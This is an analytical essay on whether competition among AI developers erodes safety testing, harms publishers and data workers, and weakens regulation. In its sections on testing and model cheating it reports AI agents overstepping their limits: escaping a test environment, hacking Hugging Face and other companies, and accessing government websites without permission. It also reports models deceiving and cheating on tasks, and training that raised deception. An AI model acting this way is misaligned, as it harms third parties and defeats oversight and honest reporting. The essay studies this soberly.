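OpenAI's documents support part of that explanation. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it needed automated tests to keep up. It said experts would also do slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

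Testing each model for less time doesn't necessarily mean less testing overall. A developer that releases eight models a year and tests each for three weeks does 24 weeks of testing, about as much as one that releases a single model and tests it for six months. But the three-week tests would miss any danger that takes two months to find.

The case is therefore decent evidence that testers had less time, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason. The people who blamed competitive pressure knew the process well, but they spoke anonymously, and OpenAI would have had some reason to automate its tests even without rivals. Records of what the shorter tests missed would help settle the question.

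Companies have also run models internally without all their usual protections. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan of GovAI said that companies had not done enough adversarial testing and had switched off cybersecurity safeguards on internal models. Chan thought this might have contributed to recent incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

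Competition may have contributed to this, but part of it has another explanation. OpenAI deliberately tests versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, because testers can't measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to try. That is a good reason to remove refusals during a test, but it doesn't justify running the test without monitoring or in a poorly isolated environment.

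### Decisions to slow down

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is some of the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour. OpenAI said its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It also expanded its monitoring of internal models, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. It wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

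The episode also tests a promise OpenAI made in its 2025 framework, to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra models might have such capability. It applied its strictest security rules to work on them and paused much of that work, but allowed some training and tests to continue. It did not say whether the new rules were the Critical safeguards it had promised to specify. OpenAI slowed down much more than a company that cared only about speed would have, but perhaps less than its framework required.

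#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

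OpenAI held back a finished or nearly finished product because of safety tests, even though it had strong rivals. This is hard to explain if competition always makes a company release whatever it has.

But holding the model back may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests. An agent that deceives its users and ignores its limits is a bad product, so some of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI's own customers. The announcement also came a day before executives were due to meet President Trump, when the company was under pressure over earlier incidents. The delay was short, too. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two to seven weeks after the original model might have appeared.

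The decision would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had held back a model that was safe for customers but dangerous to everyone else, or had delayed it for six months while a rival took its business. Still, it shows that alignment tests can stop a launch at a leading company, though the same company could decide differently next time. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

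Anthropic has slowed some of its work too, as Zarkesh's letter acknowledged.

### How often models cheat

If competition had pushed every developer down to the same low standard, their models should behave about equally badly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, found nothing of the kind. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

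| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model here cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The companies face broadly similar competition, so competition alone can't explain the differences. Two of the most capable models on the market had the lowest rates of cheating, which suggests that a developer doesn't have to tolerate cheating to stay competitive.

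But the table doesn't compare companies' safety standards directly. Google made both the third-best and the worst of these models, so a developer's choice of which model to improve may matter as much as its general attitude to safety. The tracker also measures a failing that annoys customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix it. A model that rarely cheats could still be easy to misuse for a cyberattack.

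The figures also cover only one point in time, while a race to the bottom is a change over time. If one developer's cheating rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8% and another's from 30% to 50%, both would have got worse while remaining far apart. To test the prediction, Gray Swan would have to repeat the same scenarios on several generations of models and compare the changes with the strength of competition. Even then, older models might cheat less only because they are less able to find ways to.

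### Training models to compete

An experiment on language models can isolate something that the conduct of companies can't. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained models to win over an audience and then measured whether they became less honest. (Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, whose name has become shorthand for competition that makes everyone worse off.)

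El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played the audience, comparing competing messages and choosing the ones each member preferred. In one method, the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. In another, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate language model then checked the messages for deception and other harmful content.

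These are the paper's headline results:

| Task | Competitive gain | Change in harmful content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

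The problem appeared even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The audience preferred some deceptive messages, and training made such messages more common, although nobody rewarded deception itself.

The increases are relative, so the largest may sound worse than it is. If 2% of posts contained disinformation before training, a 188.6% rise would bring the share to about 5.8%, which would still be a bad result for a 7.5% gain in engagement.

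The experiment also can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training models to persuade. A monopolist that trained a model to sell as much as possible might get the same deception, because customers would still respond to exaggerated claims. Researchers could isolate the effect of competition by training one group of models against rivals and another to persuade the same audience without rivals, then comparing their honesty at equal levels of success.

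Simulated customers may also be easier to fool than real ones. They couldn't return a disappointing product, warn their friends or refuse to buy from the same seller again, so sellers didn't face the usual commercial penalties for lying. The models were far smaller than those of the leading developers. The experiment is good evidence that optimising for an audience's approval can damage honesty, but it provides little evidence about whether executives cut safety budgets when a rival gets ahead.

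#### Role-playing the race

Earlier evidence about companies' decisions comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

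The companies usually ended up racing, and players often emphasised safety to governments while giving it a lower priority internally. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government intervened. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so a race didn't always have a single winner.

The evidence from the game is weak because it consists of what three facilitators remembered, although an independent expert questioned them in a structured way. The game was also always a race against rivals, so it can't show how much safety the players would have given up without them. Finally, players who neglected safety in an afternoon's game didn't put their company or their lives at risk.

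### Why the cause is hard to establish

AI companies have a clear motive to hurry. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep improving their models and justify enormous valuations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But a motive doesn't establish what a company did, or what it would have done without rivals.

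No frontier developer has operated without rivals in recent years, so developers that face competition can't be compared with one that doesn't. Several things have also changed at once. Between GPT-4 and o3, for example, competition grew, models became more capable, companies began to release them more often, and automated testing improved. Any of these changes could shorten a safety review.

Timing can also mislead researchers, because a company may act before its rivals do. Anthropic, for example, changed its policy because of what it thought its competitors might do later. If companies anticipate one another in this way, a researcher who looks for safety cuts only after a rival's launch will miss some of them.

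Companies' public explanations don't settle the question either. A company that has cut corners has reason to credit efficiency, while one that wants regulation, or an excuse for a broken promise, has reason to blame competition. Leaks are also selective, because employees are more likely to contact a journalist about a test that managers shortened than about one that went as planned.

### The records that would settle it

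Companies hold most of the evidence that would show whether competition reduces testing. For each model, a researcher would need the planned launch date, the date when testers received a nearly final version, the tests they planned and the tests they finished. The researcher could compare these with the dates of rivals' launches, particularly launches the company did not expect.

Suppose testers usually plan to spend 40 days on a model, but average 38 days when no rival launches anything unexpected in the meantime and 28 days when one does. A rival's surprise launch then seems to shorten testing by about 10 days. If testing times typically varied by about 15 days, a researcher would need some 35 launches with a surprise from a rival and 35 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. No single company has that many, but five companies with seven major launches a year each would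 have 70 in two years, which would be enough if about half coincided with a surprise.

Testing time should be considered alongside the number of serious faults found before and after launch. If testers work faster because they have better tools, they should find about as many serious faults before launch as they used to, and customers should not find more afterwards. If competition has made the tests worse, testers will miss more faults, although a more capable model may also have more faults to find.

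A company's safety spending can rise while its share of the research budget falls. If safety spending grows from $100 million to $200 million while the total research budget grows from $1 billion to $4 billion, the share drops from 10% to 5%. Researchers would need both figures, along with the number of safety staff and the computing power those staff actually received. A company might also label ordinary product testing as safety work, so researchers would have to use the same definition of safety work every year.

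The most direct evidence would be a record of each launch decision showing who objected, what they had found, who overruled them and whether anyone mentioned a rival's plans. One example of such a record is the 2023 Microsoft email in which Sam Schillace stressed the value of launching first. Records of decisions to delay are also relevant. If OpenAI's managers knew in September that a competitor was about to launch and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, that decision would be stronger evidence than any public statement about safety.

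## Who bears the cost: publishers, workers and the public

A company under pressure from rivals will try to save on everything it buys, but only some suppliers can refuse a bad offer. Nvidia doesn't have to accept a low price for its chips, because plenty of AI developers want them. Someone who labels training data for a few dollars an hour may have no better job to go to. Competition among strong firms therefore tends to shift costs onto the people with the worst alternatives, even if nobody sets out to exploit them.

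The standard theory of who bears a tax gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. Let D be the percentage by which buyers purchase less when the price rises by 1%, and S the percentage by which sellers offer less when it falls by 1%. In a competitive market, sellers bear a share D / (D + S) of a new cost. If D and S are both 0.9, each side bears half. If D is still 0.9 but S is only 0.1, because the sellers have to keep selling at almost any price, they bear 90%.

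Monopoly and a race to the bottom can hurt the same people, so they are easy to confuse. One test is to imagine another large buyer entering the market. If sellers would then get better offers, they were suffering from a lack of competition among buyers. Economists call the resulting power over suppliers monopsony. If the new buyer would have to pay as little as everyone else to survive, the sellers need a common rule, such as a minimum price. For example, breaking up a dominant search engine might leave websites with three companies that each fear being the only one to pay for content.

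### The bargain between websites and search engines

For most of the web's history, sites let search engines copy their pages and got visitors in return. They made money by showing those visitors advertisements or selling them subscriptions.

Site owners can use a text file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may visit. With two lines, they can ask GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, to stay away from the whole site. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022, but obeying it is voluntary. It worked fairly well while crawlers belonged mainly to search companies that wanted websites' goodwill.

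AI developers also wanted the pages, but people can use a model trained on an article without visiting the page. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited 14,000 web domains that supplied AI training data. It found that, in about a year, sites had responded by fully restricting at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites later research which found that restrictions grew more slowly after this first surge, while a small but increasing number of sites invited AI crawlers in.

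Most popular websites still don't block AI crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) found that, of 6,368 such sites whose robots.txt files it could read, 16.8% blocked GPTBot but only 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler, which can bring visitors. AnswerIndex had first put the GPTBot figure at 25.2% because it counted sites that refused to show their robots.txt file as blocking all crawlers. The difference between the blocking rates for the two crawlers suggests that many site owners still accept crawling in exchange for visitors and object mainly to crawlers that offer nothing in return.

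#### Crawlers that ignore the file

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt. Over 40 days they studied 130 self-identified bots on 36 websites that their university managed. On one busy site they tried three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some of the apparent violations came from impostors using the names of compliant bots. An earlier and much smaller study had more encouraging results, with six of the seven AI bots it observed respecting the file as promised.

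Data from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, suggest that compliance then got worse. About 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in publishers worrying about this.

A bot can also ignore the file because its owner thinks the rules don't apply. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) describes a bot that reaches sites that have disallowed it. OpenAI reasons that the bot, much like a browser, fetches a page because a user asked for it. The distinction is reasonable for a single page, but the publisher still loses a reader if ChatGPT summarises that page.

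Sites also pay for the extra traffic. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. The foundation's donors pay for this traffic, which serves companies worth far more than the charity.

#### Why publishers can hardly refuse Google

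A publisher can block OpenAI and lose little search traffic, but it would lose much more by blocking Google. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined data from 13 news publishers and found that Google Search accounted for 37% of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. The CMA's consultation paper *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (January 2026) concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their content.

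Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for ordinary search results and for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above them. When the CMA wrote its paper, a publisher that wanted to stay out of the summaries but remain in the results had to use a setting that also removed the short description under its link. In research published in 2019, before it added AI to search, Google found that showing so little detail cut traffic to publishers by 45%.

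Publishers that stay in can also lose visitors. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a Google results page with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to one without. Part of the difference may be because Google shows summaries for questions that are easy to answer in a few sentences.

Publishers may lose traffic even when they block AI companies that have no search monopoly. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that publishers lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers, and three separate sources of traffic data give similar figures. Few people were reaching news sites through chatbot links at the time, so lost links are unlikely to be the main reason. Blocking may instead have reduced direct visits from people who had seen a publication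 mentioned in an AI answer. Publishers already in trouble may also have been more likely to block, which would exaggerate the effect.

#### What regulators had ordered by late 2026

The CMA imposed its final *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) on 3 June. Google must let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without ranking them lower in ordinary search results, tell them how people interact with their content in AI answers, and credit its sources clearly. Most of these obligations were due to take effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page.

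Google announced an opt-out on the day of the order. It planned to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). A second order, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank search results objectively and without discrimination, including in AI features.

Many publishers had wanted Google to go further and use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one without blocking the other. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as better controls, but chose the controls because it considered them more proportionate. British publishers now have a right to refuse, but they aren't entitled to payment. The CMA expects the right to refuse to help them negotiate payment, and says it will consider further measures if it doesn't.

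Turkey's formal requirements go further. In November the Turkish Competition Authority (2026) announced an investigation into Google's AI search features, along with interim measures adopted on 8 October. The measures require Google to reflect the economic value of news content in its terms and prohibit it from letting a publisher's choice about AI affect the publisher's visibility elsewhere. But Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, notes that the announcement gives no deadline and doesn't say how Google should comply.

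The European Commission is still investigating Google. DW reported that the Commission wanted to know whether Google paid publishers too little or imposed unfair conditions on those that wanted to stay out of AI summaries. In the summer of 2026, the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that a publisher that opts out may disappear from the part of the page people see first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publishing groups complained to the Commission in October about the same lack of control, but released no traffic figures.

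#### Competition among publishers

An opt-out reduces Google's power over each publisher, but publishers also compete with one another. Suppose ten similar news sites each get 100 visits a day from Google, and AI answers based on all ten cut this to 70. A site that withdraws alone gets 60, because Google can write the same answer from the other nine and no longer links to the tenth. If all ten withdraw, the answers become less useful and each site gets 95. No site therefore has a reason to withdraw alone, even though all ten would gain by withdrawing together.

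The CMA gave foreign publishers the same rights as British ones over answers shown to British users, partly so that a publisher that opts out is less likely to lose readers to rivals that can't. But equal rights don't give any publisher a reason to opt out first. To have one, publishers would need to bargain together, which competition law often treats as a cartel unless the government allows it.

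Collective rules can also fail if the other side has a good alternative. When Canada required large platforms to pay for news in 2023, Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in the country. Meta's business depended much less on news than small Canadian newspapers depended on readers from Facebook.

Crawling the web for AI training is a clearer case of harm from competition. No AI developer needed a search monopoly to copy the web, and a developer that paid for everything while its rivals paid for nothing would have had higher costs or less data. OpenAI has since signed licences with large publishers, including one with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A local newspaper has much less to offer and can't easily afford to sue.

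Another European remedy is meant to weaken Google's monopoly directly. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, describes rules that make Google share search data with rival search engines and AI chatbots at prices based on cost. If this creates several strong search services, publishers will be able to refuse one and still reach readers through the others. But they may all answer questions with publishers' work, so publishers could gain bargaining power and still lose visitors.

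### Online labour and data labelling

AI developers also need people to label images, compare chatbots' answers and write examples for models to learn from. Anyone with an internet connection can do some of this work, so workers in Nairobi, Manila and Ohio may compete for the same task.

In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Kotaro Hara and colleagues examined data on 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks from the website, where businesses and researchers post small tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. Workers spent unpaid time looking for tasks, abandoning ones they couldn't finish and doing work that buyers rejected. The average buyer paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying buyers posted far more tasks.

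Arindrajit Dube and colleagues found evidence in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020) that buyers' market power contributes to this, although a glut of workers alone could also explain it. They used ordinary tasks and experiments to measure how the supply of work on Mechanical Turk responded when a buyer changed its pay. A buyer that cut its pay by 10% lost only about 1% of the work, an elasticity of 0.1.

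In a simple model, a buyer that makes full use of this power pays workers a share ε / (1 + ε) of the value they add, where ε is the elasticity. With an ε of 0.1, the share is 9%. With an ε of 5, where workers would quickly leave for another buyer, it is 83%. It is surprising that buyers on Mechanical Turk have this power, because there are thousands of them and few can be large in the usual sense. But buyers set their prices without negotiating, and workers can't easily tell which of the thousands of available tasks pays best, so another buyer would help them little if they couldn't find it.

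#### Contractors between the developer and the worker

Much of the larger-scale work goes through contractors. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya had read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for harmful text. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their employer, Sama, was due to receive $12.50 for each hour of work, though Sama said this also covered managers, offices and other costs.

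A contractor may itself be in a weak position. In early 2023, after a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union, the Australian company Appen raised the pay of American workers who rated Google's search results, from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. A year later Google ended its contracts with Appen, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. There is no good evidence that the pay rise was the reason, but a contractor that can lose such a large customer at a few weeks' notice has to be careful about its costs.

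Competition between developers can also raise pay. As models improved, developers began to need doctors, lawyers and programmers to check the models' work. In 2025 the recruitment company Mercor said that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. These experts have other well-paid jobs to go back to, and several rich companies want their time.

Workers without scarce skills have gained much less. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) and found median pay of $15 an hour. At the typical 29 paid hours a week, that comes to about $22,600 a year. Because a union and an advocacy group ran the survey, it may have reached more dissatisfied workers than a random sample would have. American wages are also a poor guide to wages in Kenya.

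#### Minimum pay

If pay is low because employers have the power to hold it down, a moderate minimum wage should raise pay without eliminating much work, but employers will stop buying work that is worth barely more than the current wage. John Horton tested this in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* by randomly assigning different minimum hourly wages to employers on an online job market. Pay rose and hiring fell only slightly, but employers bought substantially fewer hours. They also chose more productive workers, who needed less time to finish.

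This result is good for workers who keep their jobs and bad for those the minimum wage was most meant to help. It suggests that buyers had some room to pay more but would not simply absorb the cost. Horton also found many of the same effects when the platform later set a minimum for everyone.

Some platforms set their own minimum pay. Prolific, which recruits people for research and AI training, requires buyers to pay at least $8 an hour. The European Union's Platform Work Directive makes it easier for platform workers to gain employee rights, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. But the directive covers only work done in the EU, so AI developers can still buy data labels produced elsewhere.

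That possibility puts pressure on governments too. Former moderators of Facebook content sued Sama and Meta in Kenya over pay and working conditions. In 2024 a bill in the Kenyan Senate proposed to protect the foreign clients of outsourcing firms from such claims. President William Ruto, who wanted more outsourcing jobs for young Kenyans, publicly supported the change.

### Governments competing for investment

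Governments that loosen rules or cut taxes to attract investors can end up in the same position as the firms. Suppose two countries each tax $100 million in profits that can't move, and another $100 million goes to whichever country has the lower rate, or is split evenly if the rates are equal. At 30%, each country collects $45 million. If one cuts its rate to 25%, it collects $50 million and the other collects only $30 million. If both cut, each collects $37.5 million and neither has gained any investment.

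A small country has more reason to cut first. If it had only $20 million in immobile profits, making the same cut alone would raise its revenue from $21 million to $30 million. New Jersey was in a similar position when it loosened its company law in the nineteenth century.

American states now compete for data centres by offering tax breaks. In 2025 Good Jobs First, which campaigns against wasteful subsidies, estimated that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in revenue as a result. Residents bear the cost through higher taxes or poorer services, although some towns gain construction jobs and a larger local tax base.

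#### The delay to the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Job and loan applicants bear much of the risk of the delay, because they can seldom choose which software is used to assess them.

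Fear of losing business played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris that February. But the Commission also had a practical reason to delay, because the technical standards setting out how companies should comply weren't ready. A government with no foreign competitors might have delayed the duties for that reason alone.

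The Commission also proposed to drop companies' general duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and to have governments encourage such training instead. This change is harder to explain by the missing standards, because the duty had applied since February 2025 and didn't depend on them.

The AI Act is an unusual case of regulatory competition because a company can't escape it by moving. It applies to anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU, wherever they are based. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the result the "Brussels effect", in which companies that want to sell in a large, strict market find it easier to follow that market's rules everywhere. A looser law in Texas is therefore less of a threat to Europe than a lower tax rate in Ireland would be.

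A few powerful companies can put pressure on governments by withholding their products. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. This use of market power works best when customers have few good alternatives. Countries could respond to competition with a shared minimum standard, but to resist a threat like Meta's they would need more suppliers or their own AI.

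American states have both tightened AI rules and weakened proposed ones. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with a law closely modelled on it. Copying California gave New York stricter rules than it had before, but weaker ones than its legislature had originally passed. The original version allowed fines of up to $30 million, and changes agreed with the governor cut the maximum to $3 million.

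#### Tax, labour and environmental rules

The evidence for a race to the bottom is strongest for corporate taxes. The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23% by the early 2020s. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux and colleagues studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999 and estimated that when other countries cut their rates by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. Revenue did not collapse, partly because governments also closed loopholes and corporate profits grew.

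More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum effective tax rate of 15% for large multinationals, which is about as close as the world has come to a common rule. In January 2026, after the United States threatened to retaliate, they agreed to exempt US-based companies from the agreement's main provisions.

In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found some evidence of a race to the bottom in labour rights. Across 135 countries, weaker standards in one country tended to go with weaker standards in its competitors. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in written law, and strongest among countries whose standards were already low. In *Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?* (2007), Layna Mosley and Saika Uno found that developing countries with more foreign direct investment had better labour rights, while those that traded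 more had worse ones. This may be because multinationals that build their own factories care more about their reputations than anonymous subcontractors do.

The evidence for a simple race to the bottom is weakest for environmental rules. David Konisky (2007) found that American states adjusted their enforcement of pollution laws in response to competing states, sometimes tightening it and sometimes loosening it. Rich countries have mostly tightened their environmental laws since 1970, while trade between them grew. Complying with pollution rules is usually a small part of a company's costs, so relaxing them does little to attract factories.

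Given this mixed record, it seems worth watching how governments enforce AI laws as well as what the laws say. A strict law could have little effect if the regulator has too few engineers, even if no parliament votes to weaken it.

### Low prices and wide access

These arrangements also benefit many people with little power. A student in a poor country can use a chatbot for free, and a small charity can get a document translated for almost nothing. If AI developers had to negotiate with every website before training a model, perhaps only the richest developers could build one.

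The benefits to users can be very large. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various free services. The median answer for search engines was about $17,500 a year. Collis and Brynjolfsson later used similar methods to estimate that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, far more than its makers earned from them. These figures come largely from hypothetical questions, and people might answer differently if real money were at stake.

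The same reply applies to labour. A wage that looks terrible in California may be better than the alternatives in Nairobi, and a rule that doubled the price of labelling might eliminate the job. Some of the work did disappear in Horton's experiment.

But large total benefits don't show that the people who bear the costs get a fair share, or that the low price depends on treating those people badly. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on its service, and $50 million of that goes to low-paid labellers. Doubling their pay would raise its costs by 1%. The extra $50 million would matter much more to the labellers than to customers, although a contractor whose whole business is labelling could not double pay on its own.

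Users may also lose out later. If AI answers take away most of a local newspaper's income, readers will get free summaries of its reporting until it stops sending reporters to council meetings. Chatbots may then have no other source to summarise. Nobody knows yet how close most publishers are to that point.

### How to separate the two causes

Once Google's new controls let publishers opt out page by page, several publishers could run an experiment. On some subjects, each would withhold a random half of its articles and compare the traffic to the two halves, which would show what a publisher loses by refusing alone. On other subjects, they would all withhold everything at the same time, with the regulator's permission, which would show what publishers could gain by refusing together. In the earlier example, those figures are a loss of 10 visits and a gain of 25. A large gap between them would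 suggest that competition among publishers is an important part of the problem.

To test whether Google's market power lowers what it pays publishers, researchers could check whether it pays less for the same content than AI developers that don't control search. They could also check whether its offers improve where rivals win a larger share of searches. If offers stay low even in countries with several strong search services, breaking up Google would probably not help publishers much.

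For labelling, the most useful records would show how much the developer pays, the contractor keeps and the worker receives for the same hour of work. High contractor profits would suggest that contractors have power over their workers. If contractors barely break even while developers could easily pay more, developers hold the power. If neither has much to spare, low pay comes mainly from competition, and a minimum rate for all companies would work better than action against any one of them. Researchers should also repeat Dube and colleagues' measurements on today's labelling platforms, since their estimate of 0.1 may be much too low for workers such as doctors who have other offers.

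Researchers studying AI laws could look at how governments respond when a competing government changes its rules. In a race to the bottom, governments would follow a competitor that loosens its rules but not one that tightens them. Researchers would also need to know which companies had threatened to leave or withhold products, and how many carried out the threat. If governments mostly give way to a few large companies whose products have no substitute, an international minimum standard would leave part of the problem in place. If they give way just as readily to small companies that could easily be replaced, the main cause is competition between governments.

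## Whether agreements between rivals can hold

Rivals who all want a slower race can promise one another to slow down, but each must trust the others to keep the promise. In 2026, AI companies and governments signed two voluntary agreements and proposed several stricter ones. Four factors help predict whether such an agreement will hold: whether it limits speed, whether anyone can check compliance, whether breaches are penalized, and which rivals remain outside it.

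| Agreement or proposal | Limit on speed | Way to check | Penalty | Who is outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None | Auditors that the companies hire | None | Microsoft, Amazon, foreign developers |
| Paris Call, 9 November | None | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None announced | Google, Meta, the US and China |
| Amodei's proposed law | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Audits, and evaluators inside companies | Government could block risky training | Developers beyond the law's reach |
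| Altman and Brockman's limits | Ceilings that rise as safeguards improve | A shared measure of capability | Not settled | Any lab that doesn't agree |
| US–China statements | None | None | None | All other countries |

So far, companies have signed only agreements that leave their speed alone. Everything that would limit it is still a proposal.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an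 outside auditor will check it again, and an independent board committee will make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

A company could do all of this while training new models as fast as its chips allow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An audit might still reveal a fault that takes three months to repair, but the company itself would decide whether to wait.

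The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some with the White House in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors' findings have no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

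An auditor who depends on a company for business also has a reason to go easy on it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. According to The Decoder, a framework it published in June 2026 proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

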